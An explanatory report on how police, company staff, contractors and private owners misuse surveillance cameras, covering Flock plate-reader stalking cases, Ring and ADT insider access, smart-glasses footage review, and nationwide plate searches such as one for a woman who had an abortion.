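Suppose cameras record a driver 25 times a week. Ten of those sightings come from two cameras, one that the driver passes at 7:40 every weekday morning and another at 5:20 every weekday evening. One week of these sightings is enough to show when the driver leaves, which way they go and when they come back, and so when the house may be empty.

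One week of sightings cannot show a weekly habit, because a regular Thursday appointment and a single errand both appear once. Thirty days include at least four Thursdays. If each trip has a 50 percent chance of passing a camera, the chance of seeing the car on at least two of four Thursdays is 69 percent. Over 21 days, with three Thursdays, it is 50 percent. For the average car, even 30 days give only about 15 sightings, which may show one regular trip and little else.

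A missing sighting is harder to interpret than a recorded one. Flock's cameras capture 97 percent of passing cars and read 93 percent of plates correctly, according to the Institute for Justice, so a car that passes a camera leaves a correct plate record about 90 percent of the time. A driver who passed the same camera every weekday morning would still seem to skip at least one morning in about two weeks out of five. Anyone who read that gap as a night spent elsewhere would often be wrong.

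The records don't show who was driving, either. A couple who share a car share a record.

### Alerts and linked records

Operators can search for where someone has been or get an alert showing where they are now. Police hot lists draw largely on national databases of stolen cars and missing people, but Norfolk's users can also create their own and then get alerts without searching again or being at a desk.

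An alert goes out of date quickly, because a car travelling at 30 miles an hour is half a mile away a minute later. It is far more useful to someone who knows the driver's routine. If the camera near her office sends an alert at 5:20, he can expect her home in 20 minutes. Flock also sells Real-Time Routing, which uses past records to suggest which way a car is likely to go after it passes a camera. Norfolk has bought neither this nor Convoy Analysis, but the Institute for Justice points out that users can make the same inferences by going through the records by hand.

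Even a sparse camera network may be enough for someone who wants to confront a woman. They need only one timely sighting, so it doesn't matter if the cameras miss her for most of the day.

Linking camera sightings to other records reveals details that the cameras don't capture. Vehicle registration is the simplest link, because it includes the owner's address, which removes most of the uncertainty about where a driver lives. Flock has piloted a tool that connects vehicles to their owners and to other people associated with them, according to the Innocence Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which cites reporting by 404 Media. The tool drew on public records, commercial data and hacked or leaked data.

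A restaurant photograph posted to social media the same evening gives a place and a time, the kind of point the uniqueness studies use. With two or three such posts, an operator can look for the car that was nearby each time. Phone data work the same way, and Farzanehfar and colleagues compare a person's movements to a fingerprint that can match that person across separate datasets.

In 2020 Baltimore police flew camera planes that covered about 90 percent of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and they kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but a federal appeals court found that police could still identify them by using other information, such as where the dots went. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) draws on the group's audit of the Baltimore programme and argues that courts should likewise judge Norfolk's plate readers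 as part of the wider surveillance system they feed.

### Moments or movements

The city argues that its fixed cameras photograph a car only as it passes, and do not follow it or record where a trip began or ended. On days when the cameras photographed the plaintiffs' cars more than once, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. In January 2026 the judge ruled for the city, writing that the system has "many thousands more blind spots than it has 'unblinking eyes.'" The decision is on appeal.

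The gaps in the camera record make it impossible to reconstruct a whole day. The plaintiffs' experts could estimate a likely route between sightings, but only with computer models of regional traffic. The Institute for Justice (2025) overstates its case when it says the network records nearly every trip people take, because on many days the cameras did not photograph the plaintiffs' cars at all.

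The city's most striking figure, that the camera clusters cover 0.1138 percent of more than nine million feet of road, is much weaker. That is about two miles, or 58 feet per camera, which is just the patch of road in front of the lens. A tollbooth covers even less of a motorway and still records every car that passes through. Norfolk's police put the cameras at busy intersections and on the ways in and out of the city, and tried to leave no route around them. How often the cameras record a car is a better measure of what they reveal, and for the plaintiffs it was two or three times a day even by the city's count.

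Sightings at the same few moments each day can reveal a routine, such as a commute, without continuous tracking. The judge accepted that the network can sometimes link a car to one church or business, or roughly reconstruct one route. He did not think this amounted to tracking the whole of a person's movements, which was the legal question. But knowing one church and one route may be enough for a violent partner to find someone who is hiding from them.

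Norfolk's best evidence is that the plaintiffs' experts could not use the city's plate records to identify any place or person the plaintiffs had visited, beyond those the experts already knew about. This suggests that a stranger with only a login would learn fairly little from the records. But a woman's former husband already knows where she works, which friends she would stay with and where her mother lives, so he can learn from a single sighting two streets from her mother's house what an expert would need weeks of records to guess.

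## Police officers who track people they know

The Washington Post found at least 50 American officers who had been charged with misusing license plate readers or accused of it. Of these, 26 allegedly spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman they wanted to meet.

### What the counts include

The Post's reporters read thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which published the investigation in August 2026. The 26 is a minimum, because in other cases the authorities had not said whom the officer was looking for. Officers used Flock's system in 46 of the cases and competing products in the rest. By late September the Post's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras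 in Indianapolis* (2026). InvestigateTV counted more than 70 cases.

The Institute for Justice, the law firm behind the Norfolk lawsuit, keeps a longer list. It relies on news reports and public records and covers only fixed cameras, leaving out readers mounted on patrol cars. The list had more than 140 examples when the firm published it on August 12, 2026, according to *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse*. By October 15, the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279, which break down as follows:

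| Category | What the institute puts in it | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking | An officer tracks a partner, an ex, a hoped-for partner, a romantic rival or a relative | 82 |
| Non-law-enforcement use | Personal misuse of other kinds, or misuse that nobody has described | 131 |
| Error | A camera misreads a plate, or an officer misreads the data | 36 |
| Other misuse | Policy violations, unauthorised data sharing and the like | 28 |
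| No category given | | 2 |

The errors are mostly wrongful stops, some at gunpoint, and do not involve insider abuse. Much of "other misuse" is agencies sharing data they had promised not to share. That leaves about 215 cases of individual misuse, nearly all since 2022.

The 82 stalking cases are also a minimum, because the institute puts a case under non-law-enforcement use when police announce a firing without giving details, and moves it if the details come out. In early September, that category included three police employees in Savannah, Georgia. By mid-October the institute had moved all three to stalking, after learning that they had allegedly searched for an ex-girlfriend, a romantic rival and the father of one employee's child. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a separate page that lists only stalking, had 90 cases by mid-November.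 But some cases under non-law-enforcement use are minor, such as officers who looked up their own cars.

The institute wants courts to require a warrant for these searches, so it has a reason to want a high total. But each entry links to a news report or public record that readers can check. Most entries describe allegations that no court has yet decided.

States that investigate misuse less will find fewer cases, so the places on the list may also reflect enforcement more than behaviour. Georgia has about 3 percent of the American population but accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents listed in late August, according to *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026). Misusing plate data is a specific crime in Georgia, and the Georgia Bureau of Investigation investigates local officers for it. In July, the bureau announced that it had arrested the five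 officers fired in Albany.

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, told the Post that the 40-odd Flock cases were "an infinitesimally small number" and "truly a nonissue". The number is small, and even 215 cases would be about one for every 650 of Flock's 140,000 active users. But the ratio counts only people who were caught, and Ulevitch was comparing them with all officers, most of whom may never have had a reason to be tempted. It also leaves out what each case involved.

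### Four cases

In 2022, the police chief in Braselton, Georgia, met a woman on a dating app. After they separated in late 2023, he began texting her about where she had been, such as the grocery store, a date or the doctor, sometimes within minutes and from an office 15 miles away. She put three cameras around her home, ran a hidden-camera detector over the walls and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. In July 2024 he told her that he had looked her up in Flock, but said he had done so only once. Months later she entered her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. The site listed hundreds of searches over about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of plate readers. He died the following April,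 before trial.

In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer used Flock to check whether his pregnant girlfriend had gone to a clinic for an abortion, according to an investigator's affidavit. He labelled his searches "welfare" checks. He allegedly texted her that he had verified she did not go, and added, "You continue to lie". Flock could not have verified that, because she could have taken another road or another car. The affidavit alleges that he then tried to get her medical records from the clinic, confronted her at home and called her up to 19 times a day.

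The Menasha officer pleaded no contest in August 2026 to one count of misconduct in office, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Both sides had recommended three months in jail. The judge gave him six, along with three years' probation and a ban on police work, after the woman told the court about repeated physical abuse (WTAQ, *Judge rejects plea deal, gives ex-Menasha officer 6 months for tracking ex*, 2026). Two days later the judge refused to release him during an appeal, although his lawyer argued that the appeal would outlast the sentence (Charniak, *Former officer denied bid to stay out of jail during appeal*, 2026).

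A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, texted his ex-wife one morning, demanding to know where she had taken their children. She had driven them to her father's house for breakfast. Later he described the children's day care and the restaurant where she had celebrated her birthday. She told police that she had kept the day care's location from him out of fear. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking, received 18 months' probation, and lost his job and his state police certification.

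A jury in Riverside County, California, convicted a former sheriff's deputy on 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorised access to electronic data, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Prosecutors described a months-long campaign against his former fiancée, in which he followed her around town and hid a camera in her roommate's bathroom. Plate searches seem to have been a small part of the campaign. His lawyer told the Post that the case focused on the deputy photographing the plate of a man who had driven away from a bar with her, and that he did it out of concern for her.

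The sentences seem to depend more on what else the officer did than on how often he searched. *Flock search misuse* (Mandella, 2026) reports that a Milwaukee officer accused of nearly 180 searches for a woman he was dating and her ex-partner got probation and a fine. The institute says that nearly all of the officers on its stalking list faced criminal charges and lost their jobs. One exception is a lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, who got a two-day suspension for using Flock dozens of times to monitor several people, one of them in a "contentious familial relationship" with him. Lenient outcomes are probably underrepresented, since quiet reprimands seldom make the news.

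### Thousands of searches

In 2026 departments and reporters began to examine search logs more closely, and some of the numbers they found were far larger than the Georgia chief's 600. None of the figures in this table has been tested at trial:

| Place | Alleged searches | Whom the officer searched for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufkin, Texas | More than 10,000 | Ex-girlfriend and people she knew | Indicted on 100 felony counts |
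| Greenfield, Indiana | More than 6,000 | Wife, ex-girlfriend and others | Facing over 400 felony charges |
| Kingsville, Texas | 5,300 | City officials in a nearby town, among others | Resigned during the investigation |
| Albany County, New York | More than 4,000 | Mostly an ex-girlfriend | Charged |
| Indianapolis, Indiana | 3,759 in 10 months | Wife and two close acquaintances | Charged |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 in about four months | Mother of the officer's child | Charged |
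| Jackson County, Indiana | More than 2,000 in about eight months | Ex-girlfriend | Charged |

The Jackson County deputy allegedly ran all of his searches on a single plate (Mojo 102.9 (2026)). Learning where an ex-girlfriend works does not take 2,000 searches. The Indianapolis total averages about 12 searches a day, and someone who searches that often is checking where a person is now.

The Kentucky officer kept searching for his ex-girlfriend at the same rate, about 12 times a day, after a court ordered him to stay away from her. According to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, she obtained the protection order after he harassed and threatened her. Investigators counted 241 searches between April 17 and May 6, while the order was in force and his login still worked. He had entered drug investigations as his reason, though she had never been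 the subject of one. Flock's audit software flagged the searches in August, and police arrested him the next day.

Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged five officers in September with misusing license plate readers. One had allegedly met one woman at a workout class and another when her car was stolen, and allegedly searched a third woman's plate 178 times. Prosecutors say he arrived at one woman's gym within an hour of her at least nine times in seven weeks. He also allegedly used a search to find a woman and left a note on her car (ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026)). The women could have taken each meeting for a coincidence. Another of the five told investigators that he had used a colleague's login, left open on his laptop after a training exercise. He allegedly used it to search for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the log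 showed the colleague's name.

An officer who runs few searches can still do a lot of harm, because an alert on a car can replace repeated searches for it. In the Florida Keys, a sheriff's deputy met a young actress while working security on a television set. He added her car to a watchlist in Guardian, a rival plate reader tool, and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her, according to a police report and his dashboard video. He was arrested in March 2026.

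Some of the accused officers are women. In Mooresville, North Carolina, police charged an officer who had allegedly run 31 searches to track her boyfriend's ex-wife, giving motor vehicle infractions as the reason for most of them (ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026)). The Albany County investigator, who allegedly ran 3,000 searches for her ex-girlfriend, is also a woman. But the vast majority of the targets the Post identified were women.

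Some officers search on behalf of someone else. San Jose fired an officer who had allegedly used Flock to track a domestic violence victim for her abuser, but prosecutors did not charge the officer. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's car at the request of a drug suspect. A woman may therefore be at risk from a violent ex-husband who has never worked for the police but has a friend who does.

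### Why the victim has nowhere to turn

Someone being stalked would normally call the police, collect evidence and ask a court for protection. Each of these steps is harder when the stalker is a police officer.

Victims first have to work out whom to tell. The Georgia woman did not feel safe reporting the chief to the department he ran. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, a chief resigned after allegedly using Flock to track his ex-wife while she was seeking an order of protection against him, and allegedly telling other officers to track her too. An officer in Orange City, Florida, allegedly grabbed his girlfriend at her apartment and reminded her that he carried a gun. When she threatened to call the police, he replied, "The police are already here", according to an investigator's report. He later pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers and got five years' probation.

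Reporting to another agency does not always work either. A woman in Leechburg, Pennsylvania, told the Post that she had repeatedly warned the police department and the district attorney's office about her husband, an officer. He had sent her a screenshot of a search result showing her license plate, with the message "Plate readers dont lie". Within days, according to a police report, he came to her parents' home with a gun, shoved her and her four-year-old son and threatened to kill himself. He disputes that account, but pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression and served about 11 months in jail.

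The second difficulty is getting evidence. Someone has to get close to a car to attach a GPS tracker, and a mechanic can find it. A search leaves no trace except an entry in a log that the police hold, and many departments do not release their logs. When the Georgia woman asked for a restraining order in August 2025, the judge called the chief's conduct "concerning" but found that she had no evidence to support her allegations of current stalking. The judge suggested that she complain to the local sheriff, whose office passed the case to the state investigators who later arrested the chief. According to the logs, his searches stopped the same month that she filed.

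The third difficulty is fear, which does not depend on constant surveillance. In several of these cases the officer told the woman what he knew, by describing a restaurant or sending a screenshot. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Post that an abuser's goal is "to make themselves seem omniscient and omnipotent". One accurate text message can be enough to make the victim believe that he could be looking at any moment, and she has no way of telling which of her trips he saw.

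Several of the women began driving relatives' cars. A sheriff's deputy in Wisconsin, whose plate a fellow deputy had searched 16 times in one day, said she did not leave her house for a week. A woman in Massachusetts said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive former partner, a police officer. She found out from Have I Been Flocked that he had allegedly been using Flock and other databases to stalk her, and his department filed a criminal complaint against him.

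Most of the women whose cases are public became suspicious because of something the officer said or did. Before departments began auditing their logs, officers who told no one about their searches were less likely to be noticed, so the early cases probably overrepresent officers who wanted the victim to know.

### The same abuse with older databases

Police officers were looking up people they knew in databases long before plate readers were common. In 2016 the Associated Press asked state agencies and big-city police departments for records on database misuse. It found that between 2013 and 2015 officers were fired, were suspended or resigned more than 325 times, and received reprimands or other lesser discipline in more than 250 other cases. They had looked up romantic partners, neighbours, journalists and business associates (The Marshall Project, 2026).

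Intelligence agencies have had the same problem. Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) jokingly called it LOVEINT, after SIGINT, the abbreviation for signals intelligence. In September 2013 the agency's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases of deliberate misuse since 2003, several involving partners or former partners. On his first day with access, one man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend.

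This history lends some support to Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, who said of the Georgia chief, "He was going to do this, one way or another." Some officers do use other means to track people. A Milwaukee detective assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of Flock is now charged with misusing it himself. According to the criminal complaint, he also admitted to putting a GPS tracker on his alleged victim's car.

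Older police databases mostly held registrations, addresses and criminal records. With those, the Kansas lieutenant could have found his ex-wife's registered address but not the day care she was hiding from him, and the Georgia chief could not have texted about a shopping trip within minutes. Plate readers gave officers who were already inclined to misuse police records a way to see where a person goes. Searching plate reader data is also much easier than following someone or planting a tracker, since an officer can do it from his desk, or from bed at 3 a.m.

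### Face recognition and ordinary cameras

All three counts cover only plate readers, so they don't show whether officers abuse face recognition or CCTV less often, but both have been abused. In 2024 an officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after his department found that he had used Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of pictures collected from the web, for personal searches. He had entered a real case number to make them look legitimate. In 2006 a court in Liverpool, England, jailed two council CCTV operators who had pointed a street camera into a woman's flat to watch her undress.

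Cases involving face searches or live cameras probably stay hidden more often than those involving license plate searches. A woman who suspects that an officer is tracking her car can check a published log for her plate number. A log of face searches contains pictures, or a case number and a time, so she would have nothing to search for, and publishing the pictures would expose everyone else in them. An operator who watches a live camera may not run a search at all. The log might show that he moved the camera, if the system records that, but not that he was looking at someone he knew.

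Fewer officers may also have had the opportunity to misuse face searches. Some departments let only trained examiners run them, while patrol officers can often use plate readers from a laptop in the car. That restriction matters less as companies add face recognition and plain-language search to the software officers already use.

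## Company employees, contractors and private camera owners

Police departments and households often keep their footage on the camera supplier's servers, where some of the supplier's staff can open it. Support agents look at a customer's video to fix a fault, and engineers use it to test software. Sales staff show working cameras to buyers. Contractors label the people and objects in footage so that an AI model can learn to recognise them. Installers may not need access to the servers, because they set up customers' accounts and can add themselves as users.

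### Ring's open access

Until September 2017, every employee of Ring, which makes video doorbells and home cameras, could watch any customer's recordings, as could hundreds of contractors in Ukraine. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch recordings from inside customers' bedrooms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later sued Ring, and its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) describes in detail what staff did with this access.

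Over three months in 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He picked out cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Spy Cam". When a female colleague reported him, her supervisor told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed the report on only after noticing that he was watching just "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

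Ring restricted staff access to customers' videos in stages, and abuse continued between them. In September 2017, it began requiring customer service agents to get the customer's consent, but hundreds of engineers and contractors kept full access. In January 2018, an employee looked up a colleague by her email address and watched recordings from her camera. Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to open in February 2018. In May 2018, an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband. It was not until February 2019 that Ring began requiring the customer's consent before most staff could open a private video.

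Ring settled in 2023, so no court tested the allegations. It agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to tell the FTC about future incidents of unauthorised access. It also had to delete the videos and face embeddings it had collected from customers before 2018, along with any models and algorithms it had built from videos it reviewed unlawfully. The FTC later sent customers 117,044 payments totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

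### An installer and a sales team

Limits on which footage staff may open do not stop an installer from adding himself to a customer's account. A technician for ADT, an American home security company, added his own email address to customers' accounts in the Dallas area, sometimes telling them he needed to "test" the system. According to the Justice Department's *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021), he noted which homes had attractive women and then watched them undress and have sex. He opened about 200 accounts more than 9,600 times in four and a half years.

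A customer reported suspicious activity to ADT in 2020, and the company learned that a technician had accessed security cameras, according to Slashdot's *4+ Years in Prison for Home Security Worker Who Accessed Security Cameras*. The technician pleaded guilty to computer fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that ADT faced three federal lawsuits, asked the courts to dismiss them, and said it was resolving customers' concerns individually.

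Verkada sells cameras that schools, hospitals and businesses manage over the web, and it used them in its own headquarters in California. Ordinary employees could open the office cameras to demonstrate them to potential customers, according to IPVM, a video surveillance trade publication. In August 2019 a sales director used the product's face search on colleagues. He posted the results in a company chat channel where a group of men made sexual jokes about female staff, according to screenshots that Vice obtained. Verkada fired three employees in October 2020, only after the press had reported it, according to Fortune (2021).

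Hackers can also exploit the access that companies give their staff. In March 2021, a hacker got into Verkada's systems through a customer-support tool, CyberInsider reported. The FTC says the hacker could have watched more than 150,000 live cameras, some of them showing patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Verkada told SecurityWeek that the hacker had actually opened cameras belonging to only 97 of its 6,000 customers.

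Verkada paid a $2.95 million penalty in 2024, all of it for sending unwanted marketing emails. For the security failures, the court ordered the company to set up a security programme and undergo regular outside assessments, according to the Justice Department's *$2.95M Penalty and Permanent Injunction Resolves Lawsuit Against Verkada Inc*. Neither agency's announcement mentions the face searches.

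### Flock's demonstrations in Dunwoody

Sales access to a city's cameras caused a similar dispute in 2026 in Dunwoody, Georgia, an Atlanta suburb. Dunwoody had agreed to let Flock demonstrate its products on the city's live network. A resident, Jason Hunyar, obtained the access logs through a public records request. They showed that Flock sales employees had opened cameras at a playground, a school, and a Jewish community centre's pool and children's gymnastics room, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. Some of these cameras belonged to private organisations that shared them with the police.

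Hunyar's *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* accused the employees of spying. Flock called this false. Its reply, *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026), argues that the city had given explicit permission and that an employee had viewed the community centre's camera only once, in a routine demonstration. Some of the logged searches were tests, in which an employee typed "Star of David" to show that Flock's software would block a search for a religious symbol, and "cowboy hat" to show that it would allow an ordinary search.

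The logs record who opened a camera but not why, so they don't show that anyone was spying. They do contradict Flock's website, which said that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage". *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, published by the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, counts about 350 searches of Dunwoody's network by four Flock accounts in a year, nearly 300 of them by a demonstration account.

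Flock's defence is that the city gave permission. The parents at the gymnastics room had not, and they would have expected the camera to be used for safety rather than sales, so this is closer to repurposing than to insider abuse. Flock agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations and said it would train employees to use more public places, such as retail parking lots. The city renewed its contract with Flock.

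Reporters at 404 Media found that Flock had also left some of its Condor cameras, which zoom in on people and follow them, viewable by anyone on the internet. They saw one camera zoom in on a woman walking her dog and others film children on a playground.

### The people who label footage

Companies that train AI on customers' video usually need people to look at it first. Tesla's cars have cameras on all sides, and its staff label recordings from them to improve the driver-assistance software. In April 2023 Reuters reported, from interviews with former employees, that groups of staff had shared customers' recordings on Tesla's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One recording showed a naked man walking up to a car. Tesla had told owners that the recordings were anonymous, but former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made. Reuters could not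 establish whether the sharing had continued.

Contractors also review footage that smart glasses record in the home. Meta's glasses look like ordinary ones but have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Nairobi were labelling footage from the glasses. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, had seen people undressing and using the toilet, according to PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). In one video, a man's glasses kept recording in a bedroom while a woman, apparently his wife, undressed, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Business Standard (2026) reported that Sama banned personal phones from the office to prevent leaks. The ban limits copying but doesn't stop workers from viewing the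 footage.

Footage reaches reviewers when users opt in to sharing their data for AI training, according to Fortune (2026). Some of this footage is recorded by accident. The technology site UploadVR reports that Meta's glasses can mishear an ordinary remark as "Hey Meta", the phrase that wakes the assistant, and take a picture the wearer didn't ask for.

Meta said people review AI content to improve the product and that it gets "clear user consent" for this. But the user is the person wearing the glasses, and the woman in the bedroom had not agreed to anything. Meta paused its work with Sama and then ended the contract, saying Sama did not meet its standards. Sama denied this and said 1,108 workers would lose their jobs. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta was punishing staff for speaking out. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta about the reports, and Kenya's opened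 an investigation.

More than 70 people have sued Meta, claiming that it exposed their intimate images to the workers who label its data. In October 2026 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, asked the company what it uses for training and whether people can have their data deleted, according to *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026).

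European regulators have been clearer that the company is responsible to the people in the picture. Under the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not cover someone who films only for personal use, but it does cover the company whose AI analyses the picture. That company also may not leave it to wearers to inform the people they film.

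Hamburg's regulator went further and concluded that neither consent nor "legitimate interest" (a company's own reasons, weighed against people's rights) could justify training AI on this footage, according to Rijo (2026) in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. That finding may not last, because EU member states are backing a GDPR change that would explicitly accept legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, according to Soares (2026) in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*. They also want to drop the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed.

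### How often staff misuse their access

Companies may not know how often their staff misuse access to cameras. Ring cannot say how many employees watched customers improperly, because it had no basic monitoring of staff access before February 2019. The FTC thought it "highly likely" that numerous other incidents went undetected.

Each of these cases came to light because someone reported it or investigated. A colleague reported the man at Ring, a customer alerted ADT, and workers talked to journalists about Tesla and Meta. None of the published accounts credits a company's own monitoring with the discovery, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common the abuse is.

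Hunyar could check on Flock's staff because Flock's customer was a city, and Georgia's public records law applies to cities. A family with a doorbell camera has no similar law for checking on the company that stores its video.

### Employers, shops and landlords

Camera owners who misuse their cameras often have no organisation above them to object. Employers usually write the rules on monitoring their own staff, so excessive monitoring may not break any rules.

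Thousands of employers use digital tools to monitor their workers, and some of these tools can access the cameras in work-issued laptops and phones, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026). Someone who works from home may have that laptop open in a bedroom. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, said that many employers are open about monitoring and involve employee boards, but that employers often test the most intrusive methods on workers with the least power. University researchers also found that some common monitoring programs have passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of outside companies, but did not report that the data included video.

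AI systems increasingly watch delivery drivers as well, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Employers hope this will improve performance or safety. The psychologist Cornelius König reviewed studies of employee monitoring in 2025 and found little to suggest that it improved performance. His review weakens the usual argument for watching office staff, but it covers electronic monitoring in general, so it does not rule out a benefit from a particular camera, such as one that warns a driver who is falling asleep.

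Shops with face recognition decide for themselves whom to put on a watchlist, so a manager with a grudge could add a former employee or a customer who complained. Rite Aid's system, which led to the FTC's five-year ban, failed because it matched the wrong people. Better software would fix that problem, but it would also recognise people added out of spite more reliably.

Similarly, a landlord in a dispute with a tenant could use an apartment complex's Flock cameras to look up when the tenant's car comes and goes. The tenant would have no obvious way to find out.

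### Partners, neighbours and people wearing cameras

In a home, the person who set up the cameras usually controls the account. An abusive partner with the password can watch the living room from work, and may still be able to after moving out. A partner could also get access by adding an extra email address to the account, as the ADT technician did.

Ring's experience shows how weakly home camera accounts have been protected. Between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers broke into the devices of more than 55,000 American customers by guessing passwords or trying ones stolen from other sites. Some used the cameras' speakers to taunt children and threaten families. Ring began offering two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password, in May 2019, but less than 2 percent of customers turned it on that year. The FTC's order requires it for employee and customer accounts.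 This helps keep out strangers and former partners who know only the password, but not a former partner whose phone receives the codes.

In late 2025 Ring introduced two features for its home cameras. Search Party uses AI to look for a lost dog in footage from neighbours' outdoor cameras, and Familiar Faces recognises visitors whom the owner has labelled. Ring says owners stay in control because they choose whether to share a clip that Search Party finds and whether to turn on Familiar Faces. As with Meta's glasses, these choices don't require the consent of the person being filmed. Familiar Faces has to analyse a stranger's face to determine that it isn't a labelled one, and the technique Search Party uses to find dogs can also be used to find people.

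Ring had also planned to connect its cameras to Flock, so that police using Flock's software could ask Ring owners for footage. The companies cancelled the partnership in February 2026 amid an outcry over Ring's Super Bowl advertisement, as KTNV's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* noted. Ring said the work would have taken more time and resources than expected, and that no customer's video had gone to Flock.

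Smart glasses let their owners film people anywhere. Men have used Meta's glasses to film massage parlour workers while asking them for sex, and posted the videos to Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers, as Cole recounts. In another case, someone posted a video of a woman with her phone number. She was "bombarded" with calls, and men who had seen the video stalked her at work. Hamburg's regulator found no active face recognition in the glasses, so they cannot yet identify strangers for the wearer.

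A small white light on the glasses blinks during recording, but some owners modify the glasses to disable it. In a survey by HateAid, 61 percent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, according to Soares. HateAid is a German group that has filed a criminal complaint over the glasses. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority examined six models of AI camera glasses and advised consumers not to buy them for general use for now. A week later, Dutch consumer and online safety groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by December 24.

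## Police camera data searched for other purposes

Police also use camera data for purposes that residents never agreed to, such as finding people for deportation or looking up protesters' cars. Many of these searches include data from cameras that another town, perhaps in another state, leased to catch car thieves.

### How one search reaches thousands of towns

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes how police departments that lease Flock cameras can share the records the cameras produce. A department can keep its records to itself, let particular agencies search them, or open them to every police agency within a set distance, in the state or in the country. Ticking one box turns on the nationwide option, National Lookup. Agencies that join a regional or national lookup can automatically open their own cameras to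 the other members, according to the Texas Tribune, which gives departments that want wider searches a reason to share. Businesses can share their cameras with the police too. Police in Yakima, Washington, could search cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some of them in other states.

Police in Renton, Washington, listed 91 organisations that shared cameras with them directly, but their logs recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. The 43 cameras in Round Rock, Texas, recorded more than 676,000 vehicles in a month, and police shared the data with 1,453 agencies, over half of them outside Texas (KEDT, 2026).

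The Texas Tribune analysed a month of searches of the state police's 940 or more cameras. In June 2026, 3,075 agencies searched them about 615,000 times, or once every four seconds. Nearly half of the searches came from outside Texas. A sheriff's office in Georgia ran 6,700 of them, and a corporal there said its investigators search nationwide when they don't know enough to narrow the area. Most of these officers probably had no particular interest in Texas. More than 58,000 of the searches were for traffic infractions, including running a stop sign.

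### The search for a woman who had an abortion

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches for a woman's car, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The first went back a week on 17,684 cameras, and the second went back a month on 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks. 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* reported later that month that the second search reached cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

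The sheriff said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock said the deputies had been looking for a missing person who was never under criminal investigation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) later obtained case records that contradict these accounts. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman had taken the pills about two weeks before her partner reported her. Deputies collected photographs and the envelope the medication had come in, and asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her. Prosecutors said the law did not allow it.

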